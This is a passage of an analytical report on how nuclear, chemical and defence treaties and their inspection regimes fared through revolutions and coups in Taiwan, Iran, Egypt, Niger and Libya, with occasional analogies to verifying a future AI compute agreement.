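The Kuomintang retreated to Taiwan in 1949 but continued to represent China at the United Nations. In 1970 the Republic of China ratified the NPT as a state without nuclear weapons. On 25 October 1971 the General Assembly voted 76 to 35, with 17 abstentions, to give China's seat to Beijing, as Tiezzi (2021) recounts in *Taiwan and the UN*. Beijing later called the 1970 ratification illegal.

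An NPT member without nuclear weapons has to sign an agreement that opens all its nuclear material to the IAEA. The government in Taipei had not signed one before the UN vote, and afterwards it could not. The agency could rely only on two narrower agreements. One, from 1969, covered a research reactor that Taiwan was buying from Canada. The IAEA's *The Text of a Safeguards Transfer Agreement Relating to a Bilateral Agreement* (1972) reproduces the other, which covered American supplies. The agency, Washington and Taipei signed it on 6 December 1971, six weeks after the UN vote and three days before the IAEA's board adopted a resolution in Beijing's favour.

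Under the three-party agreement, the two governments told the agency about every reactor, machine or batch of material that the United States sent to Taiwan, and the agency listed and inspected it. The United States suspended its own older right to inspect an item while it was on the list. If the agency could no longer inspect an item for any reason, the item came off the list automatically and the American right resumed. Plutonium made in the listed reactors stayed under safeguards even if the agreement ended.

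Romania sat on the IAEA's board and sided with Beijing. In March 1972 the Romanian Embassy in Vienna (1972) reported that the agency had delayed publishing the agreement until after a board meeting so that the board would not debate it. The agency's lawyers held that agreements signed before the December resolution remained valid unless the board decided otherwise, so inspections could continue if nobody objected.

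The first inspection took place in October, mainly at Canada's request, according to *Telegram from the Romanian Embassy in Vienna to Deputy Minister Nicolae Ecobescu* (Aninoiu, 1972). Canada then sought Beijing's tacit approval, but Beijing refused. The embassy considered the inspection a violation of the resolution but advised against raising it before the board, because Beijing seemed to have little interest in the agency. It also relayed a reason for continuing inspections, that the Canadian reactor might soon be producing 10 to 15 kilograms of plutonium a year.

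The arrangement faced another test on 1 January 1979, when Washington recognised Beijing and ended diplomatic relations with Taipei. That spring Congress passed the Taiwan Relations Act, which kept the existing agreements in force, so the inspections needed no new treaty. The Act also let a nominally private body, the American Institute in Taiwan, deal with a Taiwanese counterpart.

The three-party agreement covered only American supplies, so the parties adopted a legal fiction, which the White House described to Congress in 2014. They treated all nuclear material and equipment on Taiwan as if it had come from the United States. Uranium from Australia or Canada went on the American list, and the whole programme came under inspection. A new agreement that took effect in June 2014 made this binding. It also gave the American side detailed fallback rights, including access for its own inspectors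 if the IAEA stopped work. Either side can end the agreement on a year's notice, but the safeguards continue for as long as the material stays in Taiwan.

The inspections alone did not keep Taiwan from pursuing a bomb. American diplomats reported in an undated State Department telegram, *Nuclear Safeguards in ROC*, that the IAEA's chief inspector feared Taiwan was trying to buy a plant for separating plutonium. In 1988 a senior Taiwanese nuclear official defected to the United States with evidence of secret weapons work, and Washington made Taiwan shut the Canadian reactor. It could do so because Taiwan relied on the United States for security and reactor fuel. The inspections have also outlasted Taiwan's nuclear power plants. All of them had stopped operating by February 2026, according to the Nuclear Safety Commission's *A Safe and Peaceful Spring Festival in the Year of the Horse* (2026),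 but their spent fuel remains.

Taiwan's factories make most of the world's advanced AI chips, so an agreement that tracked chips from the factory onwards would have to cover Taiwan, even though its government cannot join multilateral treaties. The nuclear arrangement is an obvious model, but the leverage would be different because the United States, which supplied the fuel Taiwan needed, now depends on Taiwan for chips.

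### Why some treaties lasted

A treaty's association with the old order is a poor predictor of whether it survived. Moscow kept the tsar's humiliating peace with Japan but abandoned Brest-Litovsk, which it had signed itself. Beijing kept a protocol that the Kuomintang had joined. The revolutionaries often denounced tyrants and imperialists, but this rhetoric mattered most where the old commitment was also burdensome.

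How much a regime had to give up explains more about which treaties it kept, particularly when the other side had already done its part. The tsar's creditors had lent their money long before 1918, so they could only withhold new credit. A country that leaves the postal union stops getting its mail. Most of the treaties that both regimes kept brought benefits every year or required them to give up almost nothing. When a regime kept a treaty that required it to give up a lot, as with Mongolia and southern Sakhalin, a stronger neighbour held the territory and offered something in return.

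Neither government really started afresh. The Soviet government claimed to be free of past obligations, but in practice this held mainly for debts, and it had offered to pay some of those. China had claimed only a right to review earlier treaties, and that is roughly what it did. Both cases are weaker evidence about arms control, because none of the treaties that Moscow or Beijing chose to keep put foreign inspectors inside the country. Taiwan did accept inspectors, but its government had survived and badly needed American protection.

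A compute cap could be an equal or an unequal treaty. If it set the same limits for both powers and admitted inspectors to both, a new regime that renounced it would immediately lose the ability to inspect the other side's data centres. But in Gan's model of a pause, one country stays six months behind the other, and revolutionaries there could reasonably call the cap an unequal treaty.

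## Iran's nuclear commitments from the 1979 revolution to 2026

Unlike Lenin or Mao, Iran's revolutionaries took over a state already subject to international nuclear inspections. The shah, Mohammad Reza Pahlavi, had ratified the NPT in 1970 as a state without nuclear weapons, and Iran's safeguards agreement with the IAEA had been in force since 15 May 1974. After the shah's last government fell on 11 February 1979, the new rulers could have left the NPT on three months' notice. They never did, although they ended many of the shah's other agreements that year.

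### What the revolution cancelled and kept

In March 1979 Iran left the Central Treaty Organization (CENTO), an anti-Soviet alliance with Britain, Turkey and Pakistan. The alliance dissolved that September. On 5 November, the day after students seized the American embassy in Tehran, the ruling Revolutionary Council cancelled a 1959 defence agreement with the United States and two articles of a 1921 treaty with Soviet Russia. Those articles let Russian troops enter Iran if another country used it as a base against Russia, and Moscow had cited the treaty when it occupied the north in 1941. The Soviet government did not accept the cancellation. Iran kept the rest of the 1921 treaty, including equal rights to sail the Caspian Sea, and still relied on it in disputes over the Caspian decades later.

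Iran's contracts fared worse than its treaties. Eight days before it fell, the shah's last government agreed to cancel billions of dollars' worth of American arms orders. The revolutionary government stopped paying the German company Kraftwerk Union for two power reactors at Bushehr, and the company left when the first was more than three-quarters built. Iran also demanded repayment of $1 billion that the shah had lent to a French uranium enrichment venture, a dispute that was not settled until 1991. The United States did not return the $400 million he had deposited for American weapons until January 2016, when it added $1.3 billion in interest.

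The 1955 Treaty of Amity, a trade and consular treaty with the United States, also survived the revolution. Either side could end it on a year's notice, but neither did, even during the hostage crisis. The United States sued Iran under it, and in May 1980 the International Court of Justice held that it was still in force. Iran ignored that case but later used the treaty to bring its own cases over American attacks on its oil platforms, frozen Iranian assets and sanctions. On 3 October 2018 the court ordered the United States to exempt food, medicine and aircraft safety parts from new sanctions. The same day, almost forty years after the revolution, Secretary of State Mike Pompeo announced that the United States was ending the treaty.

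Keeping to the NPT required little of the new rulers at first, because they regarded the shah's plan for some twenty reactors as a waste of money that made Iran dependent on the West, and many of the engineers had left. The shah had told a French magazine in 1974 that Iran would "without a doubt" have nuclear weapons, a remark his government then denied. For a few years the revolution probably held back Iran's nuclear work more than the NPT did.

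### Secret work under an unbroken treaty

Iran began breaking its safeguards agreement within about a decade. In November 2003 the IAEA reported that Iran had been working on centrifuges for 18 years. These machines spin uranium gas to concentrate uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Iran had bought drawings and parts from the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan's smuggling network. It had also imported uranium from China in 1991 and separated a little plutonium, without declaring either. Inspectors had been visiting Iran's declared sites throughout this period.

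In August 2002 an exiled opposition group exposed part of the programme by naming two unfinished sites, an enrichment plant at Natanz and a heavy-water plant at Arak. Iran had broken the rules by using undeclared uranium in experiments. Building Natanz in secret was not in itself a violation, because Iran only had to report a new plant 180 days before nuclear material arrived. In 2003 Iran accepted a stricter rule, modified Code 3.1, which requires a government to report a plant as soon as it decides to build one. It also signed an Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors access to more places than an ordinary safeguards agreement does.

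Iran never ratified the protocol. It applied it provisionally from December 2003 until February 2006, when the IAEA's board reported Iran to the UN Security Council. The Council passed six resolutions by 2010, telling Iran to stop enriching uranium and imposing sanctions when it refused. Provisional application had brought the CFE Treaty into effect early, but it also let Iran drop the protocol very quickly.

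It is hard to say how much the revolution was to blame for Iran's secret nuclear work. The work began when the new government had been in power for years and was fighting Iraq, which was using chemical weapons against Iranian troops. The shah might also have sought a bomb, though he would have depended more on American goodwill. The revolution clearly ended the close relationship with Washington that might have restrained him.

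### The 2015 nuclear deal

Iran agreed to the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA) in Vienna on 14 July 2015 with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the European Union. The agreement lifted sanctions in return for limits on Iran's nuclear programme, and its main terms ran for different periods. By American estimates, Iran could previously have produced enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb in two or three months. The limits were meant to raise that to a year.

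| Term | Duration | When Iran stopped observing it |
|---|---|---|
| Enrichment to no more than 3.67% | 15 years | July 2019 |
| No more than 300 kg of low-enriched uranium gas | 15 years | July 2019 |
| No enrichment at Fordow, a plant inside a mountain | 15 years | November 2019 |
| No more than 5,060 centrifuges enriching at Natanz | 10 years | January 2020 |
| Monitoring of centrifuge manufacture | 20 years | February 2021 |

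The deal also required Iran to resume applying the Additional Protocol provisionally and to return to modified Code 3.1. Inspectors could visit Natanz and Fordow daily, and the parties had to settle any dispute over access to an undeclared site within 24 days. The IAEA paused its investigation of Iran's earlier secret work while the deal was working, from 2015 to 2018, according to *Analysis of the IAEA’s Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025* (Albright, Burkhard and Stricker, 2025). The agency opened a new investigation in 2019.

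The JCPOA was a political commitment that nobody signed, because President Obama could not have got a treaty through the Senate. But the Security Council endorsed it in a resolution reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026). The resolution ended the earlier resolutions and was due to lapse in October 2025, ten years after the deal was adopted. It also allowed any participant to bring back the old sanctions by complaining that Iran was not complying. The sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, so no permanent member could protect Iran with a veto.

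On 8 May 2018 President Trump announced that the United States was leaving the 2015 nuclear deal. He objected that its limits were temporary and did not cover missiles. The IAEA had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits. By November all the American sanctions on Iran's oil and banks were back, including penalties on foreign companies that traded with Iran. The European governments stayed in the deal and set up a payment channel for trade, which completed only one transaction.

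Iran kept within the limits for another year. It then went past them step by step, citing a passage in the deal that treated the return of sanctions as grounds to stop performing. It enriched to 4.5 percent in July 2019, to 20 percent in January 2021 and to 60 percent that April. A law that parliament passed after the assassination of a leading nuclear scientist ended the extra inspections in February 2021. President Biden's government tried to revive the deal, but the talks failed. In November 2024, after the IAEA's board censured it, Iran announced a fourfold increase in its monthly production of 60 percent uranium, according to the Arms Control Association's *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?*

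The elected government of the United States therefore broke the deal first, and Iran's unelected leadership responded by far exceeding the deal's limits. Neither country had a change of regime in those years. The clause for restoring UN sanctions outlasted the American exit. When the United States tried to use it in 2020, nearly all the Security Council's members replied that a country outside the deal could not. Britain, France and Germany used it in August 2025, weeks before it would have expired, and the sanctions returned a month later. Iran, Russia and China dispute that this was valid.

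### What inspectors last knew

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement, over nuclear material and work at undeclared sites. The agency's May report had found clear violations but no evidence of a current secret programme, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report on Iran Is Cause for Concern*. Israel began bombing Iran on 13 June, and the United States struck three nuclear sites on 22 June. Inspections stopped when the bombing began, and by the end of the month the agency had decided to withdraw all its inspectors.

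The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement*, a June 2026 report to its board, estimates Iran's stockpile on the day the strikes began. Natural uranium is about 0.7 percent uranium-235, most power reactors use fuel of 3 to 5 percent, and weapons usually need about 90 percent.

| Uranium-235 content | Kilograms of uranium |
|---|---|
| Gas enriched up to 2% | 2,391.1 |
| Gas enriched up to 5% | 6,024.4 |
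| Gas enriched up to 20% | 184.1 |
| Gas enriched up to 60% | 440.9 |
| Enriched uranium in other forms | 834.4 |
| Total | 9,874.9 |

The JCPOA allowed Iran 300 kilograms of gas, which contained 202.8 kilograms of uranium, so the total was almost 49 times the old limit. The 60 percent material matters most because it held about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, and the IAEA's rule of thumb is that 25 kilograms may be enough for a bomb. This is roughly how Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, arrived at a figure of up to ten weapons. Inspectors had verified 432.9 of the 440.9 kilograms of 60 percent material, and the agency estimated the other eight from the plants' past output.

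Since then, the agency has been unable to say how much of this uranium Iran still has or where it is. As the attacks started, Iranian officials told the agency that they had already taken "special measures" to protect their material and would explain these measures later. Satellite images have since shown vehicles coming and going at the entrance to tunnels at Isfahan where Iran had stored its 20 and 60 percent uranium. Iran had also declared a fourth enrichment plant on 12 June 2025, and inspectors were due to visit it on the day the bombing began. In November 2026 the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was, according to Al-Monitor's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

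Continuity of knowledge is the inspectors' term for an unbroken record of seals, camera footage and accounts that lets them establish what happened to material between visits. For Iran's centrifuges, that record ended in February 2021, more than four years before the bombing, when the agency lost access to the workshops that made them. Inspectors who get back into Isfahan may be able to weigh the uranium again, but they would find it much harder to work out how many centrifuges Iran built in the meantime and where it put them. Covered chips under an AI agreement would pose the same problem. Inspectors who returned after a gap could recount the chips in a declared data centre, but would struggle to trace chips that had never reached one.

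### A closed door in peace and war

On 2 July 2025 President Masoud Pezeshkian signed a law suspending cooperation with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, replied that Iran could not suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances. On 9 September, in Cairo, the two sides agreed on a procedure for new inspections, and by November inspectors had returned to many undamaged sites. On 20 November the IAEA's board asked for a full account of Iran's enriched uranium, and Iran terminated the Cairo agreement the same day.

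Iran told the International Atomic Energy Agency on 2 February 2026 that attacks and threats had made normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable". This resembles the pleas of impossibility and necessity in international law, and Iran has a better case than Hungary had over the Danube dams, because other governments caused the damage. But both pleas would excuse Iran only from what it could not do, and only while the obstacle lasted. Of the 22 nuclear facilities that Iran had declared, 13 escaped the June 2025 strikes, and the damage doesn't explain why inspectors should stay out of those.

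Iran's other argument, which applies to every site, is that the United States sits on the agency's board, would learn what inspectors found, and could use the information for further attacks, according to The Jerusalem Post's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*. The four Western governments at that board meeting, in November 2026, called this stonewalling and said there was no technical reason to keep inspectors out. Whatever Iran's motives, the fear is reasonable, and an AI agreement would create it too. Officers who had just taken power would know that a hostile government held a list of their data centres, and might bar inspectors for that reason alone.

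The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, two days after American and Iranian negotiators held indirect talks in Geneva. The attacks killed Ali Khamenei, who since 1989 had been Supreme Leader, the cleric with the final say over the state. The Assembly of Experts, the body of clerics that chooses the leader, appointed his son Mojtaba. The constitution and most institutions stayed in place, so this was not regime change in the sense that 1979 was. The change of leader also made little visible difference to inspections. Iran gave much the same reasons for refusing them in November as it had in February, under Ali Khamenei.

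Iran and the United States signed a preliminary memorandum in mid-June to end the war. It left the nuclear issues for later negotiations, and the two governments gave conflicting accounts of whether inspectors would return, according to Al-Monitor's *UN says Iran nuclear pledge needs 'very strong' verification* (2026). But in early September American forces destroyed five Iranian oil tankers and Iran hit American targets in Jordan, according to ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026). In November Reuters still described the United States as at war with Iran, while the Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026) treated the war as having ended in June. On 12 November Trump said he did not need a deal.

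The IAEA's board voted 23 to 3 on 9 September to report Iran to the Security Council, for the first time in 20 years, with Russia, China and Niger against (Arms Control Association, *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council*, 2026). Russia and China can veto any new measures in the Council. Later that month, Pezeshkian said Iran would accept verification as part of a diplomatic agreement. In November, a senior official ruled out visits to damaged sites until the war was over and Washington had met Iran's conditions (Asharq Al-Awsat, *Iran Rules Out UN Inspections of Damaged Nuclear Sites Until War Ends*, 2026). Iran was bargaining with access to its sites, as Ukraine had bargained with its warheads. Its position was stronger than Ukraine's because it needed no foreign codes to use its uranium.

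### The debate over leaving the NPT

For years, Iranian politicians have threatened to leave the NPT. *Is Iran Planning to Withdraw From the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty?*, an analysis by the Washington-based Gulf institute AGSI, cites a new book by the former ambassador Hossein Mousavian as evidence that senior leaders have long considered withdrawing. The book describes a 2019 discussion, after the United States left the JCPOA, of suspending Iran's NPT commitments while negotiating directly with Trump.

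Threats to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) became more frequent in the autumn of 2026. Mohsen Rezaei, secretary of the Supreme National Security Council, said in August that membership had done nothing to prevent an American attack. On 20 September a member of parliament, Hossein-Ali Haji-Deligani, submitted an urgent bill to withdraw, arguing that staying in brought Iran only harm. Another member, Ahmad Bakhshayesh Ardestani, said that Iran would not leave because higher officials had instructed against it. He thought leaving made sense only once Iran had a nuclear weapon, and that even debating it could do harm (Vetogate's *مقترح برلماني إيراني للانسحاب من معاهدة عدم انتشار الأسلحة النووية* (2026)). In mid-November a senior member was still calling withdrawal a "serious national demand" (Iranian state broadcaster Press TV's *NPT withdrawal a 'serious national demand' in Iran* (2026)),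 but Iran had not given notice.

Bakhshayesh Ardestani's reasoning helps explain why Iran has stayed in the NPT for 56 years. Membership has let Iran claim a right to enrich uranium and has given Russia and China a reason to defend it. The government has also been able to shut inspectors out without leaving. Giving notice of withdrawal would make Iran's intentions look worse and could bring on another attack. Membership is therefore weak evidence of whether Iran is observing the treaty.

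Three months after giving notice that it was leaving the NPT, Iran would no longer have a legal duty to account to the IAEA for the 440.9 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. Its safeguards agreement lasts only as long as its NPT membership, whereas safeguards in Taiwan continue for as long as the material stays there. In practice, inspectors would lose little access, because by November 2026 the only site they had entered since the war began was the Bushehr power station.

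## Treaties through coups in Egypt and Niger

Egypt has kept its 1979 peace treaty with Israel, and the foreign observers who monitor compliance, through an assassination, a revolution, an Islamist presidency and a coup. Iran, by contrast, stayed in the NPT but shut the treaty's inspectors out. Niger's officers renounced their country's defence agreements with France eight days after seizing power in July 2023, and its agreement with the United States less than eight months later. In both Egypt and Niger, the generals had first promised on television to respect existing commitments.

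### Four new rulers in Cairo

President Anwar Sadat signed Egypt's peace treaty with Israel in Washington on 26 March 1979. Egypt would recover the Sinai peninsula, which Israel had captured in 1967, and Israel would get recognition, an end to the state of war and passage through the Suez Canal. Islamist soldiers shot Sadat dead at a parade on 6 October 1981. His vice-president, Hosni Mubarak, succeeded him lawfully, so there was no break in government. Israel still held the eastern third of Sinai and had until the following April to leave. This gave Mubarak a strong reason to keep the treaty until then, and he promised to do so.

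Israel left the Sinai on 25 April 1982, except for a strip of beach at Taba that it gave up in 1989 after arbitration. Egypt then had nearly all its land back, and Mubarak could have abandoned the treaty. He kept it for another 29 years, though relations were cold. After the massacre in Beirut's Sabra and Shatila refugee camps in September 1982, he recalled his ambassador from Israel and did not send another until 1986.

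Mass protests and the army forced Mubarak out on 11 February 2011. The next day the generals who replaced him pledged to honour all Egypt's treaties. MPR News' *Egypt army commits to power transfer, Israel peace* (2011) explained that the army backed peace with Israel partly because it guaranteed American aid to the armed forces. On 13 February the generals repeated the pledge in the ninth point of a proclamation that also dissolved parliament, reproduced in Scoop's *Egypt*.

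Many Egyptians disagreed. That September a crowd broke into the Israeli embassy, a few weeks after Israeli soldiers had killed several Egyptian border guards. Saboteurs repeatedly blew up the pipeline that carried Egyptian gas to Israel, and in April 2012 Egypt's state companies cancelled the gas contract, citing unpaid bills. As in Iran after 1979, a commercial contract ended while the treaty stayed in force.

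Mohamed Morsi of the Muslim Brotherhood, the Islamist movement that had long opposed the treaty, won the presidency in June 2012. Gold's *Morsi and the future of the peace treaty* describes him as pulled two ways. He had told the American senator John Kerry that Egypt would honour its agreements, but months earlier he had called for the peace treaty to be re-examined. In his first speech after winning, he promised to "preserve all international treaties and charters", according to Naharnet's *Morsi Vows to Honor Int'l Treaties, Says 'Revolution Continues'*. The treaty lets either side ask for a review of its security terms, but Morsi never formally requested one. When Israel attacked Gaza in November, he recalled Egypt's ambassador, then helped the United States broker a ceasefire within a week.

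On 3 July 2013 the defence minister, Abdel Fattah el-Sisi, removed Morsi and suspended the constitution. The treaty stayed in force, and relations between the Egyptian and Israeli armies became closer than they ever were under Mubarak. By 2018 Israeli aircraft were reportedly striking militants in Sinai with Sisi's consent.

### Soldiers in Sinai

The security annex of the *Egypt-Israel peace treaty* (United Nations, 1979) divides the border region into four zones and limits the forces in each.

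| Zone | Where | Forces allowed |
|---|---|---|
| A | Western Sinai, next to the Suez Canal | 22,000 Egyptian troops with up to 230 tanks |
| B | Central Sinai | 4,000 Egyptian border troops with light weapons |
| C | Eastern Sinai, along the border | Egyptian police with light weapons, and international observers |
| D | A strip on the Israeli side | 4,000 Israeli infantry, without tanks or artillery |

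Zones A to C would slow an Egyptian attack, because an armoured division would have to cross most of the Sinai peninsula in plain view before reaching Israel. The zones were better suited to wars like those of 1967 and 1973 than to the attacks after 2011, when armed groups in Sinai, some of them later loyal to Islamic State, began killing Egyptian soldiers and police. The treaty allowed Egypt only lightly armed police near the border to fight these groups.

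Egypt and Israel can change the treaty's military limits in Sinai by agreement, and they mostly did. Israel agreed to a few hundred extra Egyptian troops in January 2011 and to many more later. But after gunmen killed 16 Egyptian soldiers near Rafah in August 2012, Morsi's army moved tanks into restricted areas, and Israel complained that Egypt hadn't asked first. Egypt withdrew some of the tanks. In 2018 the Egyptian army said it had about 42,000 troops in Sinai. The treaty allows 26,000, but Israel had accepted the increase. In 2021 the two armies formally amended the limits around Rafah.

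Since 2024, Egypt and Israel have each objected to the other's troop deployments. Israel seized the Gazan side of the Rafah crossing that spring, and Egypt called the Israeli troops stationed along the border a breach. Israel accused Egypt of sending too many soldiers into Sinai. The Congressional Research Service's *Egypt* (2026) still described the treaty as intact in February. Middle East Monitor's *Egypt ‘categorically’ rejects invoking Sinai in Israeli finance minister’s remarks* (2026) reported that in October Egypt "categorically" rejected remarks about Sinai by Israel's finance minister, Bezalel Smotrich.

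The limit on soldiers in Sinai has therefore been one of the treaty's weaker ones, but the peace it was meant to protect has lasted 47 years. Being able to make exceptions probably helped. Otherwise, a new government facing an insurgency would have had to choose between breaking the treaty and losing control of the peninsula.

### Observers outside the United Nations

In May 1967 President Gamal Abdel Nasser told the United Nations to withdraw the peacekeeping force that had been in Sinai for a decade. The UN complied, and Egypt and Israel were at war within three weeks. Article IV of the 1979 treaty was meant to prevent a repeat. It provided for UN observers whom neither country could remove unless the other agreed or the Security Council approved, with all five permanent members voting in favor.

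The UN never sent them because the Soviet Union threatened to veto the force, according to the Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *40 Years On, the Sinai Multinational Force Still Plays a Vital Role*. On the day the treaty was signed, President Jimmy Carter had written to Sadat and to Israel's prime minister, Menachem Begin, promising that the United States would set up an alternative if the UN failed to act. The mandate of the existing UN force ran out in July 1979 and American monitors took over some of the checking, according to *Origins*, published by the Multinational Force and Observers (MFO). On 18 May 1981 the Security Council's president announced that the members could not agree. Egypt and Israel signed a protocol creating the MFO on 3 August, two months before Sadat's death.

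According to the copy published by the MFO, the protocol replaced the Security Council's approval with the agreement of Egypt and Israel, so a new ruler in Cairo cannot lawfully dismiss the observers alone. The two governments jointly appoint a director-general, who picks a military commander with their approval. The commander must come from a different country than the director-general. Michael Garraway, an Australian major general, has been the commander since March 2024, according to the MFO's *News & Media*. The US Army supplies the largest contingent and patrols the southern part of Zone C.

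The observers check each zone at least twice a month, and within 48 hours if either side asks. They report a confirmed violation to both governments within 24 hours. The offender then has 48 hours to correct it, but the observers cannot force it to.

Egypt, Israel and the United States each pay a third of the MFO's running costs, after subtracting donations from other countries. The MFO's *Independent auditor's report* records $24 million from each in the year to September 2025, plus $10 million from the United States for protecting the force. Total spending was about $86 million. The force had $27.3 million in a reserve for budget shortfalls, slightly more than one government's yearly share, so the mission would not close at once if a new regime stopped paying.

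The arrangement has depended on Egypt to keep order around the observers, and no protocol could remove that dependence. In September 2012 a crowd stormed the force's northern camp, and in 2016, after attacks by militants, the force moved many of its people to the south.

### The yearly $1.3 billion

Successive administrations have justified American military aid to Egypt, which is not part of the treaty, as a way of sustaining the peace. For decades Egypt received $1.3 billion a year. For 2026 Congress provided $1.375 billion, of which $320 million depends on findings about human rights, a condition the secretary of state can waive. Egypt must spend all of the aid with American arms companies, so they have a stake in it too. Sharp (2025) noted in *Egypt* that President Trump exempted military aid to Egypt and Israel when he paused foreign aid in 2025.

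American law stops most aid to a government that takes power in a coup. After July 2013 the Obama administration avoided applying the law by declining to say whether there had been a coup. It held back fighter aircraft, tank kits and other large items from October 2013 to March 2015. Meanwhile, Egypt bought arms from France and Russia and kept the treaty. The Biden administration and Congress later withheld or redirected $750 million over four years, again with no visible effect on Egypt's conduct towards Israel. So the aid may matter less to Cairo from one year to the next than Washington tends to assume, though these cases don't show what Egypt would do if it ended permanently.

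### Niger ends its defence agreements

Niger's agreements allowed foreign troops into the country. In July 2023 France had about 1,500 soldiers there and the United States about 1,100, mostly to fight Islamist insurgents across the Sahel, the dry belt south of the Sahara. The French troops were there under five agreements with Niger, signed from 1977 to 2020, on military cooperation and the soldiers' legal status. One of the five was only an exchange of letters. The American troops were covered by a status-of-forces agreement, which settles questions such as whose courts may try a soldier. The United States and Niger had made it through diplomatic notes in 2012 and January 2013.

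On the night of 26 July the officers who had detained President Bazoum said in their first broadcast that they would respect all of Niger's commitments. On 3 August they renounced the five agreements with France. The notice periods varied, and one was a month. By early September the junta was saying that the French soldiers were in Niger illegally. France answered that only Bazoum's government could end the agreements. That reply was weak under the test Taft applied in the Tinoco case, which was whether a government actually controlled the country.

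The argument about notice soon stopped mattering. Crowds gathered outside the French base in Niamey, the capital, and the authorities obstructed its supplies. On 24 September President Emmanuel Macron announced that the troops would leave by the end of the year. The last left on 22 December, 141 days after the junta renounced the agreements.

The Americans stayed longer because both sides hoped to preserve some of their cooperation. The United States put off calling the takeover a coup until 10 October, when it formally suspended about $200 million in aid. Its soldiers kept their bases but no longer trained or fought alongside Niger's army. In March 2024 an American delegation visited Niamey and raised the junta's dealings with Russia and Iran. On 16 March, two days after the visit, the junta's spokesman ended the agreement "with immediate effect", complaining that the United States had imposed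 it through a mere diplomatic note.

Governments often make such agreements through diplomatic notes, so Niger would have struggled to turn the complaint into a legal defence. Washington did not try to test it. In May the two governments agreed on a withdrawal by 15 September. The Americans met that date, six months after Niger ended the agreement with "immediate effect", and left behind a drone base at Agadez that had cost about $110 million.

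Niger treated a multilateral commitment the same way. In January 2024 it announced that it was leaving the West African bloc ECOWAS at once, though the bloc's treaty requires a year's notice. ECOWAS kept counting Niger as a member until the notice period ended.

### Why the two cases came out differently

| | Egypt | Niger |
|---|---|---|
| The new rulers' interest | Keeping Sinai and avoiding war with a stronger neighbour | Popular support for expelling France, and Russia as an alternative partner |
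| Who gained inside the army | The whole officer corps, through weapons, spare parts and training | Mainly the special forces |
| Outside payment | $1.3 billion a year from the United States, largely maintained after the coup | Roughly $500 million in American arms and training from 2012, then a suspension |
| Neutral observers | The MFO | None |
| How visible a breach would be | Observers, satellites and Israeli forces would notice unauthorised tanks | The junta announced the breach itself |

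I think "interest" understates what Egypt stood to lose. Renouncing the treaty would have reopened the dispute over Sinai and put Egypt's army back in a war it had lost before. Morsi, whose movement disliked the treaty most, faced the same prospect as the generals. Niger's officers gave up foreign help against an insurgency, which was a real loss, but France could not punish them in any comparable way.

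American training and equipment did not make the people who received them loyal. General Moussa Barmou, who commanded Niger's special forces and had trained in the United States, joined the junta and became its chief of staff. He was the Americans' main contact for months, but the agreement still ended. By then it gave the junta little, because the United States had responded to the coup by suspending the training and aid that made the bases worth hosting. The junta might have ended the agreement even without the suspension, since it renounced its French agreements within days of the coup. Still, Washington's refusal to call Egypt's takeover a coup kept open a channel for aid that US law closed in Niger.

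American soldiers were present during both coups. In Sinai they belonged to a force that monitored both Israel and Egypt under a treaty that had returned Egyptian land, and no ruler in Cairo tried to remove them. In Niger they were under American command alone. An AI agreement would resemble both cases, because a compute cap would restrict a state, as the limits in Sinai did, but would need foreign inspectors on site. A forbidden training run would be much harder to detect than a column of tanks.

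Two cases cannot show whether the money, the observers, the fear of war or another of the five differences mattered, because all five point the same way in each country. Egypt's four changes of ruler are not independent tests, because the same army held power before, during and after most of them. Niger was following its neighbours. Mali had renounced its defence agreements with France in May 2022, and Burkina Faso had told French troops to leave in January 2023.

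The agreements also differed in kind, and a peace treaty may be harder to leave than a basing deal. But basing deals can survive coups too. The officers who overthrew Turkey's government in May 1960 declared their loyalty to NATO in their first broadcast, and the American bases there stayed open through that coup and another in 1980.

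## Chemical disarmament in Libya and Syria through the fall of their governments

Libya and Syria both joined the Chemical Weapons Convention under pressure from stronger states, and both hid part of their chemical arsenals. The rebels who overthrew Muammar Gaddafi in 2011 and Bashar al-Assad in 2024 therefore inherited a treaty that their predecessors were breaking, whereas Egypt's generals had inherited one that Egypt was already keeping. In both Libya and Syria, the new authorities told inspectors more than the old government had, so the fall of a government can sometimes improve compliance with a treaty.

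### What the OPCW does

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since April 1997, bans making, keeping and using chemical weapons, and nearly every state belongs to it. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, implements it. Its members meet once a year, an executive council of 41 of them makes decisions between meetings, and a permanent staff, the Technical Secretariat, includes the inspectors.

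A state that joins the Chemical Weapons Convention has 30 days to declare its chemical weapons and the sites where it made and stored them. Inspectors then visit the sites, count the munitions, take samples and seal what they find. The state must destroy everything by an irreversible method, normally on its own territory and at its own expense, while the inspectors watch. It may not bury the chemicals, dump them at sea or burn them in the open.

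Declaration is the weak step because the state has to find and report its own weapons. The OPCW could search an undeclared site without the government's cooperation only if another member demanded a "challenge inspection", and no member ever has. A party can also leave the Chemical Weapons Convention on 90 days' notice, but Gaddafi, Assad and their successors all stayed in.

### Libya's mustard agent and its precursors

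On 19 December 2003, after months of secret talks with Britain and the United States, Libya announced that it would give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes. It had been under sanctions for years, the United States had invaded Iraq that spring, and in October Western governments had intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. Participants in the talks still disagree about which of these most influenced the decision. Libya joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in early 2004 and declared a stock made up mostly of precursors, the ingredients for making chemical agents.

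| What Libya had | Amount | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| Unfilled aerial bombs | More than 3,500 | Libya crushed them with bulldozers in early 2004 |
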